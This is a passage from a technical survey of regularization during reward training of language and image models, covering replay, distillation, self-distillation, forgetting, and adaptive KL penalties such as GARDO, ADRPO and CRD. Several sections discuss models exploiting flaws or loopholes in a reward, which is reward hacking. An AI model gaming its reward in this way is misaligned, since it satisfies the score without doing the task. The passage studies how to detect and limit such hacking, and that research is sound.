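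The anchor did not help by itself, but it made a large difference when the objective pushed probabilities down. Removing it from the full method returned the results to near the original level. Professional translators judged 2,000 of the texts and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The improvement was mostly in style and fluency, while the pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points, partly because the model oversimplified. On English-to-Turkish, where nobody had filtered the corrections for style, the overall gain was 4.6 points.

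### Real and generated data for image and video models

The ordinary diffusion loss is the counterpart of next-token training for image and video generators. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and Stanford, introduces DDRL, a method that combines this loss with reward training.

Ye and colleagues object to reverse KL because it compares the two models on noisy images produced by the new model. As training optimizes for the reward, these images drift into regions that were rare in the earlier model's training data. The earlier model's predictions are unreliable there, so matching them gives little protection. Small differences at each step may also add up to a large change in the images over the whole path. To test this, they trained a video model with a strong reverse KL penalty. The divergence levelled off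 midway through training, but later videos still developed unrealistic noise textures.

DDRL takes a stored picture or video, adds noise and trains the model to predict that noise. For one step, the loss is

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2-A\,\log\pi(x_{t-1}|x_t)$$

The first term uses the stored example x̃_t, noised with ε. Up to weighting and a constant, this term is the forward KL from the data to the model. The second term raises or lowers the probability of the model's own step according to the step's advantage A, scaled by 1/β.

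Combining forward KL with the unmodified reward would give the optimum with μₓ above. Ye and colleagues prove that replacing the reward with −exp(−(r − Z)/β), for a suitable constant Z, restores the usual exponential reweighting of the data. But they leave this transformation out of the algorithm they run, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their results.

The stored examples need not come from the earlier model. NVIDIA's project page describes that model as only a sampler, which developers can replace with the data that trained it. The video experiments used real data. An image experiment used pictures generated by the earlier model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and is therefore the direct test of replay. It rewarded legible text:

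| Training | Text score | ImageReward | Votes relative to DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.566 | 1.13 | not given |
| DanceGRPO, no KL penalty | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL with generated pictures | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The votes column gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred each method's pictures minus the percentage in which they preferred DDRL's. DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in text score without scoring lower on ImageReward, which training did not use. Flow-GRPO did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

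Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons of videos. On average, they preferred DDRL to the starting model and to both other methods, with each of two reward models and at both 2 and 14 billion parameters. In one setting, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL, 0.715 to 0.604, but the researchers favoured DDRL by 10.5 points. The real videos may also have taught the model something new, so anchoring may not explain the whole preference. Ye and colleagues infer from scores on other reward models that DDRL preserves variety, but they do not measure how much the outputs for one prompt differ.

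### What a store of answers leaves out

Replaying stored answers protects the abilities that their prompts call on. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a recipe that includes replay for adding Welsh and computer-terminal skills to Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model. Trial runs on a four-billion-parameter version replayed the model's own answers to chat and instruction prompts. Its score for following instructions fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay and was 88.2% with it. Its score on school mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and was 81.1% with it. Drayson changed other settings between runs, so these figures are only suggestive. For the final mixture, Drayson added the model's reasoning traces and some of its original training data, and the large model then kept its mathematics score.

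TAR's results on unseen questions show that protection can extend beyond the chosen prompts, because related answers depend on the same weights. But TAR's store had no solution for 13% of the training problems with the larger model and 20% with the smaller one, because none of the 128 samples for those problems was correct. Sampling without a prompt avoids the need to choose topics, but the text Llama produced this way resembled its pretraining data more than its conversations with users. Good retention on knowledge tests therefore doesn't show that the model would keep its conversational manner.

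Replay also passes on the earlier model's faults. A random sample of its answers contains errors and biases at their original rate, and forward KL trains the new model to reproduce them. DPH-RL and TAR discard answers that fail an automatic check, but faulty reasoning that reaches the right result still passes. StalePO protects the earlier model's translations regardless of their quality. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop a policy from improving when the old one was poor, and that it may be hard to tell in which states the old behaviour should be kept.

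## Distilling a language model from an earlier or frozen copy

Replay uses answers the developer collected before training, while on-policy distillation keeps a teacher model running throughout. The new model writes fresh answers, the teacher computes how probable each token was, and training moves the new model towards the teacher. Flow Q-Learning's distillation term is the counterpart for robot actions.

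### How the teacher's probabilities become a training signal

One round of training has four steps:

1. The new model, usually called the student, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer in a single pass. It writes nothing itself, but computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prefix.
3. For each token, the algorithm subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's.
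4. The difference serves as that token's reward. A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The student then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the signal for token *t* is

$$s_t=\log\pi_T(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

where π_T is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, it is +1.1.

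The sum of these signals, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. So on-policy distillation with an earlier checkpoint as the teacher is the K1 penalty from the section on token limits, without the task reward.

Many versions compare the two models' full next-token distributions instead of just the sampled token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the developer can then choose either KL direction, regardless of where the answer came from.

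### What each teacher can preserve

An unchanged earlier checkpoint is an anchor in the strict sense, because a student that matched it perfectly would reproduce the earlier model. Distilling from it can preserve any behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out, including mistakes, but adds no new behaviour. This is useful for prompts on which the old behaviour should stay, or for restoring an ability that other training has damaged.

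A specialist is a copy of the earlier model after reward training in one domain. It can teach a student its new skill, but it can preserve old abilities only if it still has them. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on MiMo-V2-Flash and a DeepSeek model, whose developers train specialists in separate domains and then distil them into one student. The purpose is to combine new skills rather than restore an earlier checkpoint's abilities.

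The third kind of teacher, a self-teacher, is the student's own network with a hint added to its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. Its probabilities stay close to the student's wherever the hint makes no difference, which may protect much of the old behaviour. But the teacher can favour the hint's method or wording. Even with its weights frozen at the starting checkpoint, it is not a strict anchor, because the hint still shifts the target.

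### A model that corrects itself from feedback

GRPO gives every token of a failed program the same negative score, even if one line caused the failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses error messages, which are more informative than that score, to give each token its own signal.

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) samples several programs for a problem and runs them. It then builds a prompt from the problem, the error message and, if one of the programs passed, that program. The same network reads this prompt followed by the failed attempt and recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt. In one example, the task was to return all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. With that feedback in the prompt, the probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range.

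Training reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities, computed with the feedback, and the student's, computed without it. No gradient passes through the teacher, because it would otherwise learn to ignore the feedback and agree with the student.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Training used half of the tests for each problem, and the final score used all of them. They then tested the models on following instructions (IFEval), on difficult and creative requests (two parts of Arena-Hard), and on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro). All figures are percentages:

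| Training | Programming | IFEval | Hard requests | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Imitating the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and lost 1.1 points on the other tests, while GRPO lost 1.7. But the 0.6-point gap is small and comes from one model and one training task. Both methods lost about a fifth of the creative-writing score.

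The choice of teacher weights made a much larger difference. With the student's latest weights as the teacher, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%. Using a slow moving average of the student's weights as the teacher gave 49.3%, and blending the current teacher with the initial one gave 50.6%. SDPO therefore needs some constraint on how its teacher changes, and freezing the teacher provides most of the benefit.

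### Why an informed teacher can pull the model too far

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Denser ≠ Better* that a self-teacher may move the model further from its start than the reward requires. They build on Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting tracks the KL divergence from the earlier model, measured on the new task. Lambert suggests using this divergence to gauge forgetting, since a developer can measure it without testing the old abilities.

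Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a reason why reward training forgets little, which they call RL's Razor. They argue that on-policy reward training tends towards the distribution closest to the earlier model in KL divergence, among all those that solve the new task. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this tendency and can end arbitrarily far from the earlier model if its examples come from another source.

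For a pass-or-fail task, the closest distribution has a simple form. Suppose the earlier model succeeds on a prompt with probability *z*, and the aim is to succeed with probability α. The distribution that does this with the least reverse KL is

$$Q(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha}{z}\,\pi_0(y)&\text{if }y\text{ succeeds}\\[2mm]\dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-z}\,\pi_0(y)&\text{if }y\text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

This is the optimum of the standard KL-penalised objective for a suitable β, so equally rewarded answers keep their old odds.

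Now let P be the distribution that the teacher's token targets produce, and suppose it also succeeds with probability α. Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot|y_{<t})\big)$$

The left-hand side is the excess drift, the divergence beyond what that success rate requires. It is zero only if the teacher's targets agree with Q at every prefix the student reaches. The proof relies on log(Q/π₀) having one value for all successes and another for all failures. P and Q succeed equally often, so this logarithm has the same average under both and cancels, leaving only log(P/Q).

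For example, suppose the earlier model gives each of two correct solutions 20% of the time and fails the other 60%. The nearest distribution with 80% success gives each solution 40% of the time, at a KL of 0.33 nats. A teacher whose hint contains the first solution might instead lead the model to give that solution 75% of the time and the other 5%. The success rate is the same, but the KL is 0.70 nats.

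The excess would disappear if the hint contained only the fact that the answer succeeds, and if the network applied Bayes' rule exactly, because a frozen teacher would then reproduce Q with α = 1. In practice, a hint usually contains one particular solution, and the network may not update on it by Bayes' rule.

The theorem does not show that self-distillation drifts further than GRPO. The identity holds for any distribution with the same success rate, including the one GRPO reaches, which need not be Q. *Wrong the Same Way* showed that plain policy-gradient training widens the gap between equally rewarded answers, which also causes excess drift. To connect drift with forgetting, Wang and colleagues assume that of two equally successful models, the one with higher forward KL always forgets more. This assumption is stronger than the imperfect correlation Shenfeld and colleagues found.

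### More learning, and usually more forgetting

*Denser ≠ Better* also compares SDPO with GRPO on models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. These are the results of training on mathematics, in per cent, with a frozen self-teacher for SDPO:

| Test | Earlier model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 32.7 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
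| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 81.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 86.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

SDPO gained twice as much on mathematics and lost several points on science and logic. Results in other training domains were more mixed. After training on tool use, GRPO's logic score fell to 77.4%, while SDPO's rose to 86.5%. But SDPO lowered the GPQA score by 1.3 to 4.2 points in all four domains, while GRPO never lowered it by more than 0.7.

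The differences grew when Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO was ahead after the first two stages, but by the end its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the starting level, and its tool use score had dropped from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. With a teacher that followed the student quickly, SDPO collapsed after the third stage. GRPO finished above the earlier model in every category.

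In the listed Qwen3 setup, however, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and each update used 32 questions instead of 8. Both used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels out the scale of the gradient, so the learning rate mostly determines how far each update moves the weights. Part of SDPO's larger drift in weights and answers may therefore come from its higher learning rate rather than from the teacher.

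Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues recovered most of the loss on GPQA without changing the teacher. They averaged the weights of the mathematics-trained SDPO model equally with those of the starting model, which halved its distance from the starting model. The GPQA score rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, and the logic score rose from 74.5% to 76.4%.

They also tested how often to refresh the teacher. Updating it did harm mainly when it happened at every step. With a quickly moving average as the teacher, the mean score across five tests was 65.3%. Making the equivalent change once every ten steps, with the teacher fixed in between, gave 71.8%. A permanently frozen teacher gave 71.9%, and a full copy every ten steps gave 72.9%.

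### When extra information helps retention

The case for self-distillation is stronger when the alternative is supervised fine-tuning. In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) model reasoning as a walk through a graph, in which a few difficult transitions connect clusters of similar statements. They show that self-distillation with a hint that contains only the difficult transitions changes the model only at those points, so it can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Fine-tuning on a complete solution changes the model at every point along the path and can overwrite transitions that earlier tasks depend on.

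In this model, the teacher applies Bayes' rule to a precise hint, and related tasks never require different difficult transitions from the same point. In SDPO, however, hints can contain a whole solution and the teacher is a real network, so the theory is compatible with *Denser ≠ Better*. The theory also suggests that a hint should reveal no more than the student needs.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured retention when the hint is a complete correct answer. They compared three methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Another, SDFT, has the student write its own answer and matches it to a teacher that sees the correct one. Their own method, GCD, uses the same kind of teacher but compares the two models along the text of the correct answer, so the student writes nothing during training. In each cell below, the first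 figure is the score on tool use, the trained task, and the second is the average over five older abilities:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
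| Qwen3 8B Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

SDFT retained the most on three of the four models, but it also learned the least on those three. With SDFT, the Llama model forgot nothing on average but got worse at the new task. On the largest Qwen model, SDFT retained the least, mainly because the model's instruction-following score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%. GCD learned more than ordinary fine-tuning on all four models and retained at least as much, with a gain of at most 0.8 points. A self-teacher can therefore offer some protection against forgetting even when the student does not write the answers.

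### Source of answers, KL direction and learning rate

Piskorz and colleagues varied these three choices separately. Their teachers were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, trained on medical questions, science questions or an arithmetic puzzle and then frozen. The students had 1 billion parameters. Either the student or the teacher wrote the answers, the loss used forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. The researchers ran each combination three times and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks.

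The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, the average score on the unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model wrote the answers or which KL direction the loss used. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic puzzle, teacher-written answers led to slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched pair.

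KL direction mattered more for learning the task. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The best result was almost the same with the student's answers (72%) as with the teacher's (73%). With forward KL, the lower learning rate gave almost the same task accuracy as the higher one, so most of the forgetting was avoidable.

The gradients explain why forward KL is more reliable. For a token *v*, the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the student's logit, the raw score behind its probability, are

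$$\text{forward: }\;\pi(v)-\pi_T(v)\qquad\text{reverse: }\;\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_T)\right]$$

When the student has almost stopped producing a token, the pull from forward KL stays close to the teacher's probability for that token, while the pull from reverse KL shrinks towards zero, as with the lost answers discussed earlier. Here, though, the loss covers the full distribution, so forward KL can restore the token without the student sampling it, as long as the student reaches the prefix where the token belongs.

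On-policy answers did raise success on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle by 10 to 15 points, but the gain did not reliably last through later reward training. They also affected how much of the teacher's style the student copied. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained with reverse KL on their own answers mostly kept writing in English. Students trained with the other three combinations of KL direction and answer source switched almost entirely to Spanish.

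These results weaken the claim that on-policy answers are what prevents forgetting, but they are still compatible with RL's Razor, since a higher learning rate may move the model further from its starting point. They also make the comparison in *Denser ≠ Better* hard to interpret, because SDPO's learning rate in that paper was ten times GRPO's, and a fivefold increase was enough to turn slight forgetting into severe forgetting in these experiments. However, they involved no reward training during distillation, and the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the same settings may not matter equally in larger models.

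### Forward and reverse KL in agent tasks

An agent's mistake can lead it into situations that the teacher would rarely reach, where the teacher's advice is less reliable. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, let the teacher take over some turns. The student first proposes a complete turn, and the algorithm computes *s*, the average K3 estimate of the divergence over the turn's tokens. The teacher then replaces the turn with probability s/(1 + s), which is one third at s = 0.5 and two thirds at s = 2.

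Reverse KL is an average over tokens that the student would write, so tokens from the teacher need a correction. Liu and colleagues multiply each one's loss by the student's probability divided by the teacher's. They also ran a version with forward KL. The students were small Qwen3 models, the teacher was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the tests of older abilities were IFEval and Arena-Hard:

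| Training | IFEval, 0.6B | Arena-Hard, 0.6B | IFEval, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 60.1 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 41.3 |
| Forward KL | 55.8 | 7.2 | 65.7 | 36.4 |
| Reverse KL | 64.3 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 43.6 |

Reverse KL also scored higher on the tasks themselves. With the larger student, it led by 1.1 to 4.4 points on six types of simulated household chore and a set of science experiments.

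These results favour reverse KL, whereas the replay experiments in the previous section mostly favoured forward KL. The choice of teacher may explain the difference. Forward KL pushes the student to cover all the outputs the teacher is likely to produce. These include the old answers when the teacher is the earlier model, but also the teacher's own habits when it is a different model, as with the Spanish answers. Reverse KL lets the student keep its own habits if the teacher gives them reasonably high probability.

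Liu and colleagues' reverse-KL students improved on both older tests, so they probably learned some general ability from the larger teacher as well as retaining their own. The results are therefore weak evidence about which KL direction would best preserve an unchanged checkpoint's behaviour. They also differ from Piskorz and colleagues' finding that KL direction had little effect on forgetting, although that study used single answers instead of long interactions.

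### Forgetting after distillation from specialists

In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, each on a different set of mathematics problems. They then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of the original model, using reverse KL on the student's own answers.

On the two easier mathematics tests, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. On three sets of competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Distillation therefore passed on the skill but only part of the forgetting. It also moved the weights 55% as far as reward training had, the opposite of what *Denser ≠ Better* found for self-distillation.

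The way Wang and colleagues grouped the tests exaggerates the contrast somewhat. They counted a test as outside the training domain if at least one specialist scored at most 97% of the original model's result on it. This definition guaranteed some decline in the specialists' scores on outside tests, and students that copied the specialists closely would tend to decline too.

An experiment with a different teacher partly answers this concern. Qwen3-32B generally did better than the student on the competition problems, yet the student's score on them fell 3.0 points after distillation from Qwen3-32B on narrow sets of mathematics prompts, so the teacher's own forgetting could not explain the loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the school-mathematics prompts with a broader collection, the student exceeded its starting score on all five tests. Apparently, a capable teacher protects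 an ability only if the prompts are broad enough.

Their remedy, base-preserving replay, makes the original model a second teacher. With π_s as the specialist, the loss is a weighted mixture of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{new task}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_s)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{extra prompts}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

with each divergence computed token by token on the student's current answers. Unlike replay of stored answers, this needs a collection of prompts but no collection of responses. The second term is a strict anchor, and because it applies only to the extra prompts, it does not directly oppose the specialist on the new task.

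In the reported run, the specialist supervised the student on school-mathematics prompts, and the original model supervised it on programming prompts. Five of eight scores outside the trained task were higher than with distillation from the specialist alone, while the score on the trained task was 0.18 points lower. The largest reported gain was on the 2025 AIME competition, from 60.8% to 67.5%; the original model scored 65.8%.

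The extra prompts did not include competition mathematics, so the anchor's benefit seems to have spread beyond the domain it supervised. But that test has only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each. The gain is 16 more correct answers out of 240, and the lead over the original model is four answers.

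## Choosing which outputs to anchor and how strongly

The standard KL-penalised objective uses the same β everywhere. Suppose that on each of two prompts the earlier model gives two answers equally often, and the reward favours one of them by 0.2. On the first prompt the favoured answer really is better, while on the second it exploits a flaw in the reward. On both prompts, training makes the favoured answer 7.4 times as likely as the other if β = 0.1, and 1.6 times as likely if β = 0.4. A single β therefore can't suppress the exploit without also holding back the improvement. A developer who knew where the flaw was could use 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second.

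In their work on GARDO, He and colleagues measured how much a uniform penalty limits learning. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model almost never drew correctly. After 2,000 steps without a penalty, the model drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time. With β = 0.04, it did so 9% of the time, and its accuracy on the trained task was 41% instead of 77%. The penalty limited this improvement even though drawing the right number of objects doesn't exploit the reward.

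Some methods in earlier sections vary how strongly they anchor each output. CPPO does this by a token's position, and adaptive replay does it by how much probability a stored answer has lost. The rules below mostly set the strength by how well an output scores or by how far its score can be trusted.

### Penalising only suspicious scores

GARDO applies its KL penalty, in effect a velocity anchor, only to pictures whose training score looks too good. To find them, it uses two small scoring networks that play no part in the reward. One rates aesthetics and the other, ImageReward, predicts human preference. For each scorer, GARDO computes a picture's win rate *w*, the share of the batch that the picture outscores. The uncertainty is then

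$$U=w_{\text{reward}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}\big)$$

A picture with perfectly legible text on a blurred background might outscore 95% of the batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two measures, which gives U = 0.70. If it outscored 90% and 80% on those two measures instead, U would be 0.10. Using ranks makes the three measures comparable even though their scales differ.

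"Uncertainty" is an imprecise name for this quantity, because it counts disagreement in only one direction. If the reward ranks a picture low and the other scorers rank it high, the value is negative and GARDO does not anchor it.

At the start of training, the penalty covers the 10% of pictures with the highest U. This share then grows by a tenth of its value if the batch's average uncertainty is higher than in any of the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if that average is lower than in all of them. In practice, the share stayed at around 10%.

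Even with this gate, learning slowed as training went on, which He and colleagues attribute to the frozen reference. If two pictures earn the same reward but the earlier model rarely produced one of them, the optimal policy under the KL penalty still rarely produces it. GARDO therefore replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL term exceeds 0.0001 or 100 steps have passed since the last replacement, so a 600-step run replaces it at least five times. After the first replacement, the model is anchored to a recent version of itself, as in trust-region methods, instead of to the earlier model.

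GARDO's third component is meant to encourage diversity. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance in DINOv3 features from its nearest neighbour among the 24 pictures generated for the prompt. Below-average pictures keep their original advantage, so the rule doesn't reward bad pictures for being unusual. These distances are usually well below 1, so the rule as printed works mainly by reducing the advantage of near-duplicates.

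### What the selective penalty contributes

He and colleagues trained the same image model in two separate runs, one for scene composition (2,000 steps) and one for legible text (600 steps). In the table, HPSv3 is a human-preference score, and diversity is the average feature distance between pictures for the same prompt. The table omits aesthetics and ImageReward because the gate depends on both, although He and colleagues list them among their unseen measures.

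| Training | Composition | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Penalty on every picture, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Gate and resets, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Gate, resets and diversity term | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

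(The second and third rows also drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can blow up meaningless reward differences between similar pictures. Dropping it reduces hacking slightly by itself.)

The gate and resets together kept the task score as high as in unpenalised training and prevented about 60% of the fall in HPSv3 on both tasks. They also prevented about two thirds of the loss of diversity on composition but only a fifth on text, where most of the improvement came from the diversity term. On composition, that term raised diversity above its starting level.

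No run uses the gate without the resets, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made training faster. The average penalty also differs, since a weight of 0.04 on a tenth of the pictures averages 0.004 per picture, less than half of the uniform run's 0.01. A weaker penalty speeds up training regardless of which pictures it applies to. The uniform run had the best HPSv3 score on both tasks, though at a lower task score.

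A second experiment is more informative because it also trained with the uniform penalty for longer. It used DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that adjusts the velocities directly. With β = 0.04 on every picture, composition reached 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, when HPSv3 was 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. But GARDO's diversity in this experiment was 14.6, compared with 21.8 for the original model and 13.7 for the longer uniform run, so how well it preserves variety depends heavily on the algorithm it is used with.

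A developer with two extra scorers could also add their scores to the reward. He et al. tried this with no penalty, giving the text score a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Text accuracy improved far more slowly than with GARDO.

### Two opposite responses to a high score

GARDO needs extra scorers to identify high scores that may be unreliable. Two other methods set the anchor from the training reward alone, but they use that reward in opposite ways.

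ADRPO, which Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, introduced, loosens the anchor on outputs that score well. Its coefficient is

$$\beta_0-A$$

where A is the output's advantage and β₀ a baseline strength. For images, A is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt, limited to between −1 and 1, and β₀ is 1. The coefficient thus runs from 0 for the best pictures to 2 for the worst. The reasoning is that a good output marks a promising direction, whereas a poor one is a sign that the model should stay close to what it already knew.

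Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) instead anchors outputs more strongly the higher their reward. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply the baseline strength by the raw reward, scaled to between 0 and 1. They argue that low-scoring outputs need large corrections, while high-scoring outputs are where a model exploits loopholes in the reward late in training.

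Take two pictures for the same prompt with scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and a baseline strength of 1 for both methods:

| | Low-scoring picture | High-scoring picture |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Advantage (group average 0.55) | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Anchor under ADRPO | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| Anchor under CRD | 0.20 | 0.90 |

ADRPO anchors the picture that scored 0.2 twice as strongly as the one that scored 0.9, while CRD anchors the 0.9 picture four and a half times as strongly as the 0.2 picture. If the 0.9 reflects a real improvement, ADRPO lets the model keep it and CRD slows it down. If the 0.9 comes from an exploit, CRD does more to hold the model back from it. For the 0.2 picture, ADRPO's stronger anchor rests on the assumption that the earlier model would have done better, and CRD's weaker one on the assumption that staying close to the earlier model makes the picture harder to fix.

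The rules also differ over time. Advantages within a group average zero, so ADRPO's average strength stays at β₀ unless some advantages hit the limit. CRD's average strength rises with the scores, so it acts partly as a schedule that is weak at first and strong later. If the two pictures' scores rose to 0.8 and 1.0, ADRPO would give them strengths of 1.1 and 0.9, and CRD would give them 0.8 and 1.0.

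The algebra of ADRPO's image loss suggests that its coefficient does something else too. If *u* is the velocity that leads to the generated picture and v₀ the earlier model's velocity at the same noisy image, the loss is

$$A\,\|v-u\|^2+(\beta_0-A)\,\|v-v_0\|^2$$

The two weights always add up to β₀, so the minimum lies at v₀ + (A/β₀)(u − v₀). With β₀ = 1, an advantage of 0.35 moves the target 35% of the way towards the picture, and an advantage of −0.35 moves it equally far in the opposite direction. If the anchor's weight were fixed at 1, the target would move 26% towards the picture in the first case and 54% away in the second, and the distance would grow without limit as the advantage approached −1. The adaptive coefficient therefore keeps bad pictures from destabilising training, and this benefit doesn't depend on high scores being trustworthy.

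### How Centered Reward Distillation uses two references

CRD also specifies how the model learns from rewards. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an output's reward equals β times its log-ratio to the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that constant for an image model, but it cancels if the algorithm subtracts the group's average from both the rewards and the log-ratios. CRD trains the model until these centred log-ratios match the centred rewards. For example, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and β = 1, the best image's log-ratio should end up 0.4 above the group's average and the worst image's 0.4 below it.

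CRD estimates a picture's log-ratio by adding noise to the picture and measuring how much better the new model predicts the velocity than the reference does. This estimate would become poor as the model changed if the reference were fixed, so CRD uses a slowly moving average of the model in training as the reference.

The anchor is a second, fixed reference, the original model with classifier-free guidance. In this common technique, the sampler computes the velocity with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes the original model's pictures much better, but CRD samples without it during training to save computation. Anchoring to the unguided original would pull the new model towards poor pictures, so Zhu and colleagues penalize the difference between the new model's unguided velocity and the original's guided velocity. They note that without any reward this penalty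 would teach the model to imitate guidance, so some of CRD's picture quality probably comes from its choice of reference and not from how strongly it anchors each output.

### Whether the experiments can decide between the rules

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They compared ADRPO with ORW-CFM-W2, the method with a fixed velocity anchor from an earlier section. ADRPO raised the CLIP score from 29.3 to 33.0 and left diversity at its starting level (5.1), while the fixed anchor reached 31.4 and diversity fell to 3.9. PickScore, which neither method trained on, rose from 20.8 to 22.8 with ADRPO and barely changed with the fixed anchor. But ADRPO also uses a different reward loss, which pushes the model away from bad pictures instead of giving them less weight. Fan and colleagues did not combine that loss with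 a fixed anchor, so the gain could come from either the loss or the anchor.

Their other two experiments change only the coefficient. The first trained small Qwen language models with GRPO on a reward model's scores, with β₀ = 0.04 and advantages limited to ±0.04. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in size, so this limit makes the rule close to a switch between no anchor for answers above the group's average and a double-strength anchor for those below it. The 0.6-billion-parameter model finished with five times the reward that a fixed β gave. But this reward is the score the model was trained on, so the result can't rule out reward hacking.

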